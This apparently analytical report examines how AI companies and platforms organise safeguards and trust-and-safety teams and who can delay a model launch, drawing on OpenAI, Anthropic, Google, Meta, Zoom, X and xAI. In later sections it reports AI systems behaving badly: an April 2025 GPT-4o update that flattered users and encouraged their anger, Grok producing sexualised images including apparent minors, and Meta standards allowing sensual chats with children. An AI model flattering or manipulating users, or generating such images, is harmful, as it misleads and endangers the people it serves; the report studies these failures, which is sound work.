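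The case for integration is therefore much stronger for building safeguards than for deciding whether they are good enough. Researchers and safety staff need to work together throughout training, and a shared manager can make this easier. Chen also promised safety staff a more direct role in launch decisions, but that could mean anything from giving advice to holding a veto. The most useful evidence on whether safety staff gained or lost influence would be how often they delayed a model before and after July, but OpenAI has not published either figure.

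### Fraud, harassment and child safety

Researchers may also give too much attention to rare catastrophes and too little to everyday abuse. A new method for stopping biological weapons makes a good research paper, and a frontier safety framework may require such a method before a company can release its next model. A fraud classifier, by contrast, needs small repairs every week because fraudsters keep changing their tactics.

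The Constitutional Classifiers fit this pattern. Anthropic first developed them to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for which its Responsible Scaling Policy required strong safeguards. It chose chemical weapons for the public test, although it said that the technique would work on any topic. Starting with such weapons was sensible given how much harm they could do, but it suggests that written commitments about catastrophic risks can determine which safeguards researchers work on.

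When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a catastrophic risk to assess before release, and left it to the usage policy and abuse monitoring (Fortune, 2025). This moved the problem from researchers to the staff who deal with everyday abuse. Those staff may well be better at handling it, since a propaganda campaign is easier to recognise from a group of linked accounts than from a test of one model, but they can act only after the model is in use.

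OpenAI continued to work on everyday abuse after it broke up its trust and safety division. In January 2024, a few weeks after the change became public, OpenAI (2024) described its work to prevent deepfakes and other abuse in that year's elections. By 2026 it had engineers, analysts and investigators working on fraud, child safety and violence, mostly outside research. According to Techyes' *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, gave that figure and mentioned investigators when he described the teams. The total doesn't separate people who work on scams from those who work on pathogens.

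People who worked on catastrophic risks have complained of neglect too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company was increasingly marginalising staff who focused on AGI safety. Together with Leike's complaint about computing power, this suggests that all safety work at OpenAI, whether on catastrophic or routine risks, may have been losing out to the development of new models and products.

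Teams working on some kinds of everyday abuse would gain little from research leadership, even if the leaders cared about the problem. A romance scammer may ask a chatbot only for a warm, well-written letter. The model's internal activity while it writes the letter may look much the same as it would for an honest user, so a probe (a classifier that reads this activity) has little to detect. The scammer is more likely to stand out by sending similar letters to dozens of people or by opening an account with a payment card linked to an earlier ban. Finding these signs takes account records and investigators.

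Child safety needs both research and operational work. Researchers can keep abusive images out of the training data and teach a model to refuse sexual requests involving children. Other staff match uploaded files against known illegal images, review reports and work with the authorities. If all of them reported to a research executive, the training work would probably go more smoothly, but the reviewers would have a manager with little experience of their job and few obvious reasons to hire more of them.

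## Teams under separate trust-and-safety, legal or policy leadership

A company can also take its reviewers, policy writers and investigators out of product and research and put them under their own leader. Zoom created a standalone trust and safety team in May 2020 and hired a lawyer to lead it. Until then, a specialist and a manager in customer support had handled most reports of abuse. Schools and churches had moved onto Zoom's video calls at the start of the pandemic, and strangers were breaking into their meetings with hateful or illegal material.

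*How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year* (Maxim, Parecki and Cornett, 2022) describes how Zoom's new trust and safety team inherited a single email queue for reports, which favoured the oldest complaints, the most insistent users and anyone who knew a Zoom employee. The team built software that puts the most serious reports first, wrote the company's first community standards and began keeping a record of its hardest decisions. Similar complaints, such as those about hateful meetings, were then more likely to get the same answer.

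A team with one head can still share decisions among several people. Zoom's hardest cases pass through three levels of staff and can then go to a panel of eight employees from across the company, nominated by senior leaders. Maxim and colleagues think that letting one person decide invites accusations of arbitrariness against the company, and that this person may become the scapegoat.

A separate team may also hear about new products late. Maxim and colleagues imagine a product team announcing that customers can post reviews on its website from next week. Trolls arrive immediately, and nobody has written rules for reviews or built a way to remove them.

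Other departments may see a central team mainly as a cost. Maxim and colleagues advise safety staff to tell executives early what it will cost to moderate each new feature, so that the company plans for it. Otherwise a product team can present the feature as cheap and leave the safety team to ask for money after the launch.

Zoom dealt with the shortage of engineers by sharing them. Two years after the change, the core team had 27 people, and about 35 other specialists worked with it. Most of the engineers worked only on trust and safety but reported to the engineering department. This kept them close to the product's code, but it also let the head of engineering move them to other work without reducing the trust and safety team's official headcount.

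Maxim and colleagues helped run the team they describe. As evidence of success, they report that staff cleared their queues and were no longer close to burnout, but they do not show that abuse fell.

### The executive above the head

According to TSPA, the head of a centralised team most often reports to the chief executive, the chief operating officer or the chief legal officer. Reporting directly to the chief executive signals to the rest of the company that safety work is a priority. It also lets the product and safety teams take a disagreement about a launch straight to the chief executive.

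This arrangement depends heavily on the attention of a busy chief executive, as OpenAI's staff found in March 2026 when Altman gave up direct oversight of safety. The chief executive also has to be willing to defend the team in public. Spencer Stuart warns that people in these jobs are natural targets for harassment and recommends that companies plan to protect them.

A chief operating officer usually knows how to hire and manage large numbers of people, which suits a team with thousands of reviewers. TSPA says this placement can tie safety closely to business goals, and that safety may lose when it conflicts with revenue. The chief operating officer may also have less power than the title implies. In Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn's *Fighting the Forever War*, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, recalls that Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, ran the legal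 and policy teams and most of the safety teams, but little-known product leaders chose the features and set the metrics. Stamos considers those leaders more powerful than Sandberg, who could not easily change what Facebook built.

In September 2017 Stamos told the audit committee of Facebook's board about Russian accounts that had tried to influence the 2016 US election. The investigation had been going for six months, but the directors had not heard of it before, and one of them confronted Sandberg and Mark Zuckerberg over dinner. By Stamos's account, Sandberg accused him the next morning of betraying her and Zuckerberg. Stamos had been able to inform the board without going through Sandberg, the chief operating officer, but he still had to work for her afterwards.

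Operations departments can also measure the wrong things. Stamos and colleagues cite Charlotte Willner, TSPA's executive director, as saying that many trust and safety teams grew out of customer support. Support managers track how quickly staff answer users and how often users write back. A team could do well on both measures while hate speech spread, because the victims of abuse may not be users and may never complain.

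A general counsel is a natural manager for staff who report child abuse images or answer police requests, because the law specifies much of that work. TSPA is concerned that a team under the legal chief may concentrate on compliance and have little direct influence on new products. In the United States, the law mostly protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post, and Stamos and colleagues say platforms make most safety decisions voluntarily. A lawyer who thought only about liability would therefore have little reason to act on most harassment or propaganda. The legal protection is less certain for a chatbot because it writes its own answers, so an AI company's general counsel may have more reason to worry about such content.

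Public policy chiefs deal with governments, so they know which laws are coming and how a decision will look in countries the engineers don't know well. This helps when writing rules that apply worldwide. But they also want officials to like the company, and some of those officials may break the rules.

### Twitter's legal chief and the 2022 takeover

Before Elon Musk bought Twitter, its chief legal officer, Vijaya Gadde, oversaw the legal, public policy and trust and safety staff, so the people who enforced the rules did not have to go through the executives responsible for user growth or advertising. On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter permanently suspended Donald Trump, citing the risk that he would incite more violence. Trump was one of the most followed people on the service, so a product chief judged on user activity would have had good reason to hesitate.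 Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, defended the decision.

Teams that were independent of product leadership still made mistakes. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about the laptop of Hunter Biden, the son of Trump's election opponent, under its rule against hacked material. Gadde announced a change to the rule within two days, and Dorsey said blocking the links had been wrong. Twitter's lawyers and policy staff could block a popular story without a product executive's approval and could quickly reverse the decision, but nobody in a different role had been in a position to stop them first.

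Musk completed the takeover on 27 October 2022 and dismissed Gadde the same day. The company, now called X, later gave staffing figures to Australia's online safety regulator. The eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* gives the changes since the takeover:

| Staff | Reduction |
|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff worldwide | a third |
| Safety engineers | 80% |
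| Moderators employed directly by the company | more than half |
| Public policy staff worldwide | almost 80% |

If the company counted the engineers in the first total, the engineers' share of the trust and safety staff fell by about 70%. The remaining reviewers could still close accounts that people reported, but only a fifth of the engineers were left to repair the software that finds unreported abuse and to adapt it when abusers changed their methods.

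Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that Twitter had shrunk from just under 8,000 employees to about 1,500, a cut of roughly 80%. By these figures, trust and safety as a whole apparently shrank less than the company did, while its engineers were cut at about the same rate as other staff. The comparison is rough because the safety total may include contractors. Still, a team inside the product group would probably have lost many of its engineers too. A separate reporting line can protect safety staff from a product executive, but not from an owner who wants a much smaller company.

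### Facebook's rule-writers and its lobbyists

Facebook's integrity engineers worked on the product side, but Monika Bickert's content policy team wrote the rules they enforced. Her team belonged to Joel Kaplan's public policy division, which also lobbied governments. When a powerful politician's post seemed to break the rules, Kaplan oversaw the people interpreting those rules and also had to stay on good terms with the politician's party.

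Some employees believed that this affected decisions. In a December 2020 presentation, which news organisations reported the following year, a Facebook data scientist alleged that the company routinely made exceptions for powerful people when it enforced its rules. The data scientist wrote that the company also routinely consulted public policy and communications staff about enforcement.

*Problem of Platform Self-Control* recounts a whistleblower's example from Trump's first presidency. When employees asked why the company did nothing about misinformation from Breitbart, a far-right news site, Kaplan reportedly replied, "Do you want to start a fight with Steve Bannon?" Bannon had run Breitbart and worked in Trump's White House. One person's account of this remark doesn't establish that Kaplan overruled a particular enforcement decision, but it is consistent with the Washington Post's report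 that executives rejected stronger action on hateful content partly because they feared a conservative backlash.

After leaving Facebook, Stamos argued that the company should separate the people who wrote the platform's rules from the organisation that had to keep governments happy. The rule-writers could still ask a lobbyist how a government would react, but the lobbyist's boss would not decide their pay or promotion.

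Facebook replied that public policy was one of several teams it consulted on difficult decisions, and that it enforced its rules regardless of anyone's political position. Consulting that team is easy to defend, because a government can block a service or threaten its local employees, and the company should know about those risks before it removes a minister's post. Zoom's trust and safety staff work closely with the company's government relations team for similar reasons.

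But Facebook's reply does not address Stamos's concern about who manages the rule-writers. A company can consult lobbyists on content policy without putting them in charge of it, just as it can ask the sales department about a ban without letting the head of sales decide. There is less reason to expect a separate content policy team would have handled the most prominent cases differently, since Zuckerberg could still have decided them under the same political pressures.

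### Google moves its AI reviewers

Google's Responsible Innovation team reviewed projects against the company's published AI principles. According to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, the team belonged to the office of compliance and integrity in the global affairs division. It completed more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot. The Wired report of the same title, which OODA Loop excerpts, gives the team's size as about 30 people. If they did nothing else, they had about 15 person-days per review, which is enough to read documents and question a project's leaders but probably not to test a large model thoroughly.

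In early 2024, Google moved 90% of its responsible AI innovation team to trust and safety, which fights abuse of the company's services, and left the rest where they were. Jen Gennai, who founded the team, had suddenly left her role as its leader. Sources told Wired that nobody appeared to have lost their job. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that employees had doubts about whether the company could keep its promises on responsible AI.

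The transfer gave the reviewers new managers and colleagues but kept them within global affairs, which also included trust and safety. This could have improved their work, because someone who reviews a chatbot before launch benefits from working with people who know how criminals abuse email and video.

The move also put them in a department that handled emergencies. Bloomberg's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety* (2024) reported in March that Google was laying off fewer than ten people from one trust and safety group while asking the group's members to be on standby over the weekend to fix problems with the Gemini chatbot. It is not clear whether any former Responsible Innovation staff were affected, but reviewers who spend a weekend working on a failing product have less time to review products before launch.

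Google said in *Building for our AI future* (April 2024) that it had recently moved some responsibility teams into its central trust and safety team, where it was investing more in testing AI. It was moving others from its research division to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

In August 2026 Google moved staff in the opposite direction. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave DeepMind for global affairs in a reorganisation in early September. The move would bring the team closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some people inside Google feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

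A safeguards team that leaves the laboratory may see new models later and know fewer of the engineers who can explain them. It may also lose some independence because of its new division's other work. Suppose the team finds that a new model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. The finding could help lawmakers who want stricter rules for AI, while lobbyists in the same division might be arguing that such rules are unnecessary. A manager could delay or weaken the finding without suppressing it, by asking for more tests or a softer summary.

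However, the team no longer reports to the people who build the models and want to release them. Google exchanged one conflict of interest for another, and no public evidence yet shows which is worse. The team's record of delaying or changing launches before and after September would help answer that, but launch timing also depends on many other factors.

### Meta's chatbot standards

Meta's rules for its chatbots show that review outside the product group can fail too. In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering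 staff had approved them.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked. A spokesman said the company should never have allowed such conversations.

The review appeared thorough. Lawyers' and policy staff's bonuses do not depend on a chatbot's popularity the way its product managers' might, and an ethicist is employed to notice this kind of problem. Reuters did not establish why each of them approved the passages, but several explanations are plausible. A lawyer may have checked whether the examples were legal and left someone else to judge whether they were wise. A policy executive may have concentrated on politically sensitive topics. Because the document was so long, each reader might also have skimmed the sections that seemed to belong to another department.

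With several approvers, nobody may feel responsible for the whole document. A single head of trust and safety who owned the standards would at least have known that any mistake would be theirs, but would still have needed staff to test the rules on realistic conversations. Zoom's safety team did something similar with its executives when it was writing its standards. The team showed them invented events in the design of the real product, had them vote on each one before any discussion, and brought the most disputed cases to a second meeting. Voting on specific examples is better evidence that executives have read them than a signature at the end of a 200-page document.

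The case is weaker evidence against separate leadership itself. Engineering staff also approved the standards, so the decision was shared rather than made by an independent safety department. It is not known whether anyone objected and was overruled. Meta's approvers may have lacked the power to insist on changes, which would call for giving them more authority, or they may have had that power and missed the problem, which would call for better reviewers.

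### Douek's wall

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar who studies online speech, made the best-known argument for separating enforcement from the rest of the business in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). Douek argues that lawmakers and scholars wrongly treat content moderation like a court system, in which moderators judge posts one by one and users appeal. On a large platform, correcting individual errors does little to improve the system that produces them. Douek would rather regulate the decisions a company makes before anyone posts, including how it organises its staff.

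One proposal is a "separation of functions", modelled on government agencies that keep the people who write rules apart from those who enforce them. Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022) quotes a draft in which Douek calls for separating the enforcers from staff whom the company judges on other goals, such as product growth or political lobbying. The enforcers would report through a separate chain of managers.

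Reporting on Facebook had described lobbyists or a growth team interfering with decisions that moderators had reached. In an interview with Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*, Douek argued that it is better to prevent such interference than to correct it on appeal, because appeals are slow and help only those who bring them. Douek gave the example of banks, which keep staff with conflicting incentives apart.

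Appeals also correct wrongful removals much more than failures to remove. Douek reports that the Oversight Board, the outside body that hears appeals about Facebook's decisions, received 20 times as many appeals from people who wanted their own posts restored as from people who wanted someone else's removed. Douek sees no reason to think that Facebook wrongly removed posts 20 times as often as it wrongly left them up, since people care more about their own posts.

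The imbalance is probably greater with a chatbot. A wrongly banned user knows about the ban and can appeal, as tens of thousands of Anthropic's users have done. But someone targeted in a fraud that a stranger is planning with a chatbot's help can't see the conversation and has no decision to appeal. If a sales team quietly persuades an enforcement analyst to ignore a valuable customer's violations, no outsider is likely to complain, so it is more important that the company prevents such interference.

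Suppose a biotechnology company that spends millions of dollars a year on an AI model keeps triggering the classifier for biological weapons. Its account manager tells the enforcement analyst that the customer is a legitimate laboratory and will leave if the blocks continue. The analyst needs to know whether the laboratory is legitimate, but the threat to leave shouldn't affect the decision. Under Douek's proposal, the account manager could send documents about the laboratory, but the analyst's own managers would evaluate the analyst's handling of the case. Without that separation, a vice president who oversaw both of them might contact the analyst about the case.

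Kate Klonick, another scholar of online speech, accepts much of Douek's diagnosis. In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Klonick (2023) mainly argues that Douek misrepresents earlier scholars, who had already described moderation as a complex system. Klonick also objects to Douek's plan for a government agency to oversee reforms, including published plans and audits, and considers it dangerous to let an agency enforce a standard as vague as "quality" over people's speech. Klonick cites a factory study in which closer observation led workers to hide what they were doing, and suspects that more disclosure could produce more of the theatre Douek wants to end. These objections do not rule out a wall that a company builds for itself, but they suggest caution about relying on the company's own description of how well the wall works.

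In a favourable Jotwell review of Douek's draft, the law professor Ari Waldman warned that compliance systems can become a performance managed by the companies they are supposed to restrain. This may have happened at the American banks that appointed risk officers because the law required it, since their risk did not measurably fall. An AI company could likewise give its enforcement team a separate reporting line but a weak leader and too few engineers.

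Separating enforcers from product and research teams can also cut them off from information they need. Klonick describes moderation as a system in which people's decisions about individual posts are used to change the automatic filters. Investigators at an AI company likewise depend on engineers and researchers, who may work for product or research leaders. The company would have to let these employees share facts freely while preventing them from putting pressure on investigators, but the same message often does both. An engineer who says that a stricter setting will make the chatbot unusable may be giving an honest estimate, protecting a launch date, or both.

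The proposal is also easier to apply to enforcement than to the choice of a classifier threshold. An analyst can try to apply an existing rule neutrally, but any threshold favours some mistakes over others, so the company has to choose which it prefers. Douek recognises this in the interview, citing Facebook's ban on advertisements for masks early in the pandemic, which also caught volunteers who were making masks. At an AI company, enforcers would probably prefer a stricter threshold than product managers would, and the wall does not determine which of them should choose it.

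## Who can stop a launch

A safeguards engineer who thinks a release should wait needs someone with the authority to delay it. Several AI companies specify who has that authority in their frontier safety frameworks, but those frameworks mainly cover catastrophic risks, such as attacks with biological weapons.

### OpenAI's chief executive decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. It applies to every new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to any significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model if the earlier assessments no longer fit.

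Before a release, OpenAI staff test the model's abilities and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a danger threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs more thorough tests. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving people with basic scientific training real help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous pathogen.

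OpenAI commits not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development. Staff therefore write another report with evidence of how well the safeguards work. The group should learn from this report if testers can easily get around the misuse classifier for biological weapons. It can then recommend the release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

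The group's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision, can accept any remaining risk, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Nobody below the board has what Bain calls the "agree" role, which would let them hold up a launch.

Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and picks its chair, who has the final say within the group. A member who opposed too many releases might not get another term. Still, a chief executive would have reason to hesitate before overruling the group, because OpenAI keeps a record of its reasoning and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation.

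Sam Altman, the chief executive, also raises OpenAI's capital, which is easier with an impressive new model. The main formal check on him is the board's Safety and Security Committee. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University and does not run any part of OpenAI's business. The committee can demand reports and review decisions, and conditions that two state attorneys general placed on OpenAI in 2025 strengthen its position. The framework lets the board reverse a decision but does not require the committee's approval before each launch, so in practice the committee's power depends on how early it learns of a problem.

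### Two people decide at Anthropic

Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts write a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and the protections against them. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the report. The report and their comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether Anthropic can go ahead with its plans to develop or release models.

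Anthropic's decision-makers must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust appoints directors to the board, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Normally neither body has to approve anything, but both must explicitly approve the report if the decision depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same threat.

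This exception is sensible because a company in a race can nearly always make that argument. However, someone has to judge whether marginal risk played a "major role" in a decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, so the officer may decide whether the board gets a vote.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy appears to require both the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer to agree to a release, which would give the officer a veto. But the policy has no procedure for settling a disagreement between them. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He has the knowledge to challenge a weak assessment and the seniority to be heard, but as a research leader he also has a stake in the models' success.

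The officer's other duties include making sure the policy has enough resources, reviewing major contracts and receiving reports that the company has broken its own rules. Staff can take such a report to an executive who does not work for the officer, and at least one board member must receive complaints about the officer's conduct.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed for the relevant dangers. A smaller release between reports might still need the officer's approval, but the board and the Trust would not necessarily receive a new report about it.

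Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy also reduced the number of situations in which the company must stop, though the officer can still refuse a release. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

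### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

The other large developers have published less about who decides. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives the decision to internal governance bodies. The February 2025 version named three councils that might approve the company's response when a model approached a dangerous level of ability. One was the Responsibility and Safety Council, whose co-chairs in 2025 included Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer. Google reorganised its responsibility staff in September 2026, which may have changed these arrangements.

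Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, decide whether to release a model. The recommendation they receive must include an argument that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Under Meta's framework from the same month, an unnamed "leadership team" can approve a model, ask for more tests or require further protections.

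None of these companies has said publicly that its misuse safeguards team can veto a launch. The specialists supply evidence, and executives with wider responsibilities decide. The advantage is that someone has to weigh the benefits of a delay against its drawbacks, but the decision then depends heavily on the quality of the evidence and the route it takes to the executives.

### Which harms the rules cover

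OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of what a usage policy forbids is far less harmful. Fraud, harassment and fake sexual images can ruin lives, but they would not normally lead the Safety Advisory Group to review a model.

OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union and has a lower threshold. It covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

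Even the lower threshold excludes most abuse. If scammers using a chatbot took $5,000 each from 200,000 people, the losses would total $1 billion, but across many separate incidents. The second framework adds harmful manipulation, such as election interference. But OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with manipulation, so the addition does not necessarily give anyone new grounds to delay a launch.

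Anthropic's policy also focuses on catastrophic risks. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and the automation of research. It leaves other concerns to the usage policy and research on AI's effects on society.

It makes sense to keep these procedures narrow. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had to review every disappointing result on spam, it would have less time to review pathogen risks and might end up like the regulatory staff in Bain's example who ruled on brochure colours. But everyday abuse then needs its own launch rule, and neither company has published one nearly as detailed as these procedures.

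OpenAI tests for everyday harms before a release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how the model responded to difficult requests in several safety categories. The tests were meant to check that the model's behaviour "meets our safety bar", but the card's description of them does not give a score that would stop a launch. OpenAI also ran the tests without the safeguards that surround the model, so they could reveal that the model was too willing to help a scammer, but not that a classifier failed to detect one.

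### A fraud classifier fails two days before release

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Thursday. On Tuesday, classifier engineers on its safeguards team discover that their fraud classifier catches only 45% of scam messages written with the new model, compared with 80% of those written with the current one. The new model varies its style so much that the classifier no longer recognises the patterns it learned. Retraining the classifier will take ten days.

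If scammers make 1,000 such requests a day, the classifier will miss 550 of them instead of 200. Releasing the model on Thursday and waiting ten days for the new classifier would let through about 3,500 more scam messages than delaying the launch. The engineers could also lower the classifier threshold at once and catch 70%, but that would block thousands of honest sales emails every day.

At OpenAI, the engineers would belong to the Integrity team and tell their manager in Applied AI Engineering. Under the published frameworks, nobody has to tell the Safety Advisory Group, because fraud is not one of its categories and the losses are too small. Product Policy forbids fraud, but the ban does not commit the company to catching any particular share of it. Whoever is responsible for the launch would probably make the decision. If that person and the Integrity team disagreed, a manager above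 both would probably make it.

At Anthropic, the engineers would work in Safeguards alongside policy writers and investigators, so more people who understand fraud would probably hear about the problem on Tuesday, including the programme manager who handles launches. But the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't cover fraud, so nobody has to tell the Responsible Scaling Officer or the board.

Staff at either company can report a violation of its framework, but launching a model with a weak fraud classifier isn't a violation. Unless someone intervenes, the launch goes ahead as scheduled.

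The rules are much stricter if the failing classifier is the one for biological weapons and both companies rely on it to make the new model safe enough to release.

| Company | Failing classifier | Who must know | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fraud | Nobody outside the team, under the published frameworks | Not stated | The release goes ahead |
| OpenAI | Biological weapons | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | The release breaks the framework |
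| Anthropic | Fraud | Nobody outside the team, under the published policy | Not stated | The release goes ahead |
| Anthropic | Biological weapons | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | The same two people | The release breaks the policy |

OpenAI's safeguards report would no longer be accurate. The company commits to review its safeguards when it finds evidence that they are not working, and its Safety Advisory Group has a fast procedure for urgent cases. Anthropic commits to keep its classifiers for these weapons at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. An executive at either company could still release the model, but colleagues would know that doing so broke a written commitment.

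Both companies may have internal checklists that make fraud detection a condition of release. An unpublished checklist can work well, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company followed it, and a hurried manager can change it with little embarrassment. A modest rule would cover the hypothetical case. For example, the company could require a new model's classifiers to perform about as well as the old model's unless a named executive agrees in writing to accept the difference. If the classifiers fell short, the launch would wait until someone senior took responsibility for it, so the engineers would not have to win an argument in two days.

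### Google's reviewers and Bard

Google's release of its Bard chatbot in 2023 shows how an objection can fail before it reaches the people who decide. That March, as Google hurried to respond to ChatGPT, two reviewers on its Responsible Innovation team recommended blocking the release because they believed Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements, according to the New York Times reporters Nico Grant and Karen Weise. The team was in the global affairs division, outside the product groups. Its director, Jen Gennai, reportedly removed the recommendation and played down the risks.

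Gennai disputed this account, telling the reporters she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added to the risks listed in the document. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. She told Bloomberg she had passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, and that they had approved a limited launch with further safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

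On either account, senior leaders did not receive the reviewers' assessment in its original form. A separate reporting line protected the reviewers from product managers but not from their own director, who had to decide what to pass on. The objection may still have had some effect, since Google said such debates were the reason it released Bard only as a limited experiment.

Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem by sending colleagues' comments on a Risk Report, along with the report, to the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust. If Google had followed a similar rule, Gennai could have disagreed with the two reviewers in writing, and the senior leaders could have read both opinions.

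### OpenAI's testers and the flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter users excessively. It praised their poor ideas and encouraged their anger and doubts. OpenAI started withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI explained the decision in a post the following month. The new version had done well in automated tests and in an experiment with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

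The New York Times later identified the doubters as members of Model Behavior, a small research team responsible for how ChatGPT comes across to users. They worked close to the model and noticed a problem that the automated tests missed, as supporters of research leadership would hope. They were overruled because they had no measurements to counter the experiment's results. This is an example of the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, in which people favor goals that are easy to measure over goals that aren't. The Preparedness Framework was little help to the team because it covers dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, and flattery doesn't increase those.

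OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and bad personality as "blocking concerns" in its safety reviews. It would block launches over them even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user experiments looked good.

This rule is a good answer to what went wrong in April, because testers no longer need a number to be taken seriously. But the post did not specify who could invoke the rule or who could overrule them. The rule also concerned the model's own behaviour, so it would not clearly apply to the fraud classifier, whose engineers have a number but no rule requiring anyone to act on it.

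### The dispute over ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of product policy, told colleagues she opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. She also believed that OpenAI's protections against child exploitation content were too weak and that the company could not adequately keep adult content away from teenagers.

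OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI also said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work. The public evidence does not show which account is right. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the timing could make other employees more careful about opposing a launch.

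The feature missed its December date. Fidji Simo, then chief executive of applications, moved it to early 2026 because OpenAI wanted to get better at estimating users' ages first. The executive responsible for the product therefore accepted at least part of the concern about teenagers. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely.

Beiermeister's objections may have contributed to that decision, but there were also commercial reasons. Altman has urged staff to put ChatGPT's main business ahead of "side quests", according to The Next Web, and OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora. Beiermeister's authority over the rules for using a product did not include the power to stop it. The harms were outside the Preparedness Framework, so the decision stayed with the executives who ran the product and the company.

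### Grok's image editing

The objectors at Elon Musk's companies had even less success before release. In late December 2025 xAI, which then owned the social network X, made it easy for X's users to edit other people's photographs with its Grok chatbot. Many users asked Grok to undress women, and some asked it to undress children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

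The Washington Post later reported that X's safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. Those staff worked for the social network, while xAI's researchers and engineers built the model. CNN reported that Musk had long been unhappy with restrictions on Grok that he considered excessive. It also reported that three members of xAI's small safety team, including its head of product safety, announced around the same time that they were leaving. They did not give reasons.

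Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that people who used it to make illegal content would face consequences. On 9 January the company limited image editing on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California had opened investigations.

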